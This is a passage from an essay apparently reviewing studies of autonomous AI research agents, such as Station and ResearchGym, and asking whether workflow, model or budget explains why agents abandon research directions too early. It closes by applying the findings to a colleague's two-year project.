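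The additions do seem to have had an effect, since the agents changed direction less often with them. After 71.7 percent of the reflections, the next experiments deepened or checked the work already under way. That share would be more informative with a comparison, because agents might often continue in the same direction anyway.

The box-pushing paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have been trained on it. This could inflate every score on the task, though it would not easily explain why Station did better than other systems running on the same models.

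Persistence was still limited. Many of the findings that Station missed required agents to build on an earlier discovery for a long time. In the box-pushing task, for instance, the agents found signs of planning but never worked out that the program plans both forward from its current position and backward from its goal. They also spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers considered uninteresting, and a rule against changing direction would prolong that work too.

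The 48-hour rule in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had much the same purpose as Station's Supervisor, but it applied to exploration in general, and a subagent could waive it. Station's agents had to name a direction and get permission to leave it. That may be why Station's rule worked better, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Model, workflow or budget

Agents in these studies mostly did not give up early for lack of money or chips. Both Opus 4.8 agents stopped with more than half their credit unspent, and extra time and money did not help the agents in ResearchGym. The exception was the GPT-5.6 Sol run, which ended because the agent spent its credit too fast.

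The workflow matters. Cai and colleagues raised the average score with the same model and budget by changing only the points at which the agent forked its work and cleared its memory. Station's results got worse when Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and the reflections. But the studies mostly measured the quality of the results, and only Station's figures show directly that agents changed direction less often.

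But the model also matters. In pilot runs with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning turned off, the agents read less of the literature and finished their papers within a few days. More reasoning improved the papers, but the agents still committed early. Kirgis and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to redesign the workflow to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the agents had rejected whole approaches after one small test, and none of its changes solved the main problems.

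Branching may still be necessary with better models. Cai and colleagues gave logic puzzles of many sizes to three models of different strengths. Repeated runs gave similar results when a puzzle was very easy or far too hard for the model. Results varied most between runs when the model achieved about half of what a specialized program could. If laboratories give stronger models harder problems, the results will probably still depend on which approach an agent happens to choose first.

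For tasks with a reliable score, the workflow seems to be the main reason agents abandon directions early, and a laboratory can easily change it. For open questions, the model's judgment seems to matter more, because an agent has to decide whether a failed test was large enough to count against an idea. Most of the procedures that Kirgis and colleagues tried did not improve that decision. Station's commitments helped, but they can only keep agents on a direction, and somebody still has to judge whether it is worth pursuing.

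The colleague's project would be an open question for most of its two years. If his laboratory left ten agents alone with it, as the optimists suggest, the agents would probably replace his method with something easier within days. The laboratory would do better to commit them to his method until an agreed date and restart them from the same files every few weeks. Nobody has tried this for close to two years, and even in the ten-week run, people had to step in when the agent got stuck.
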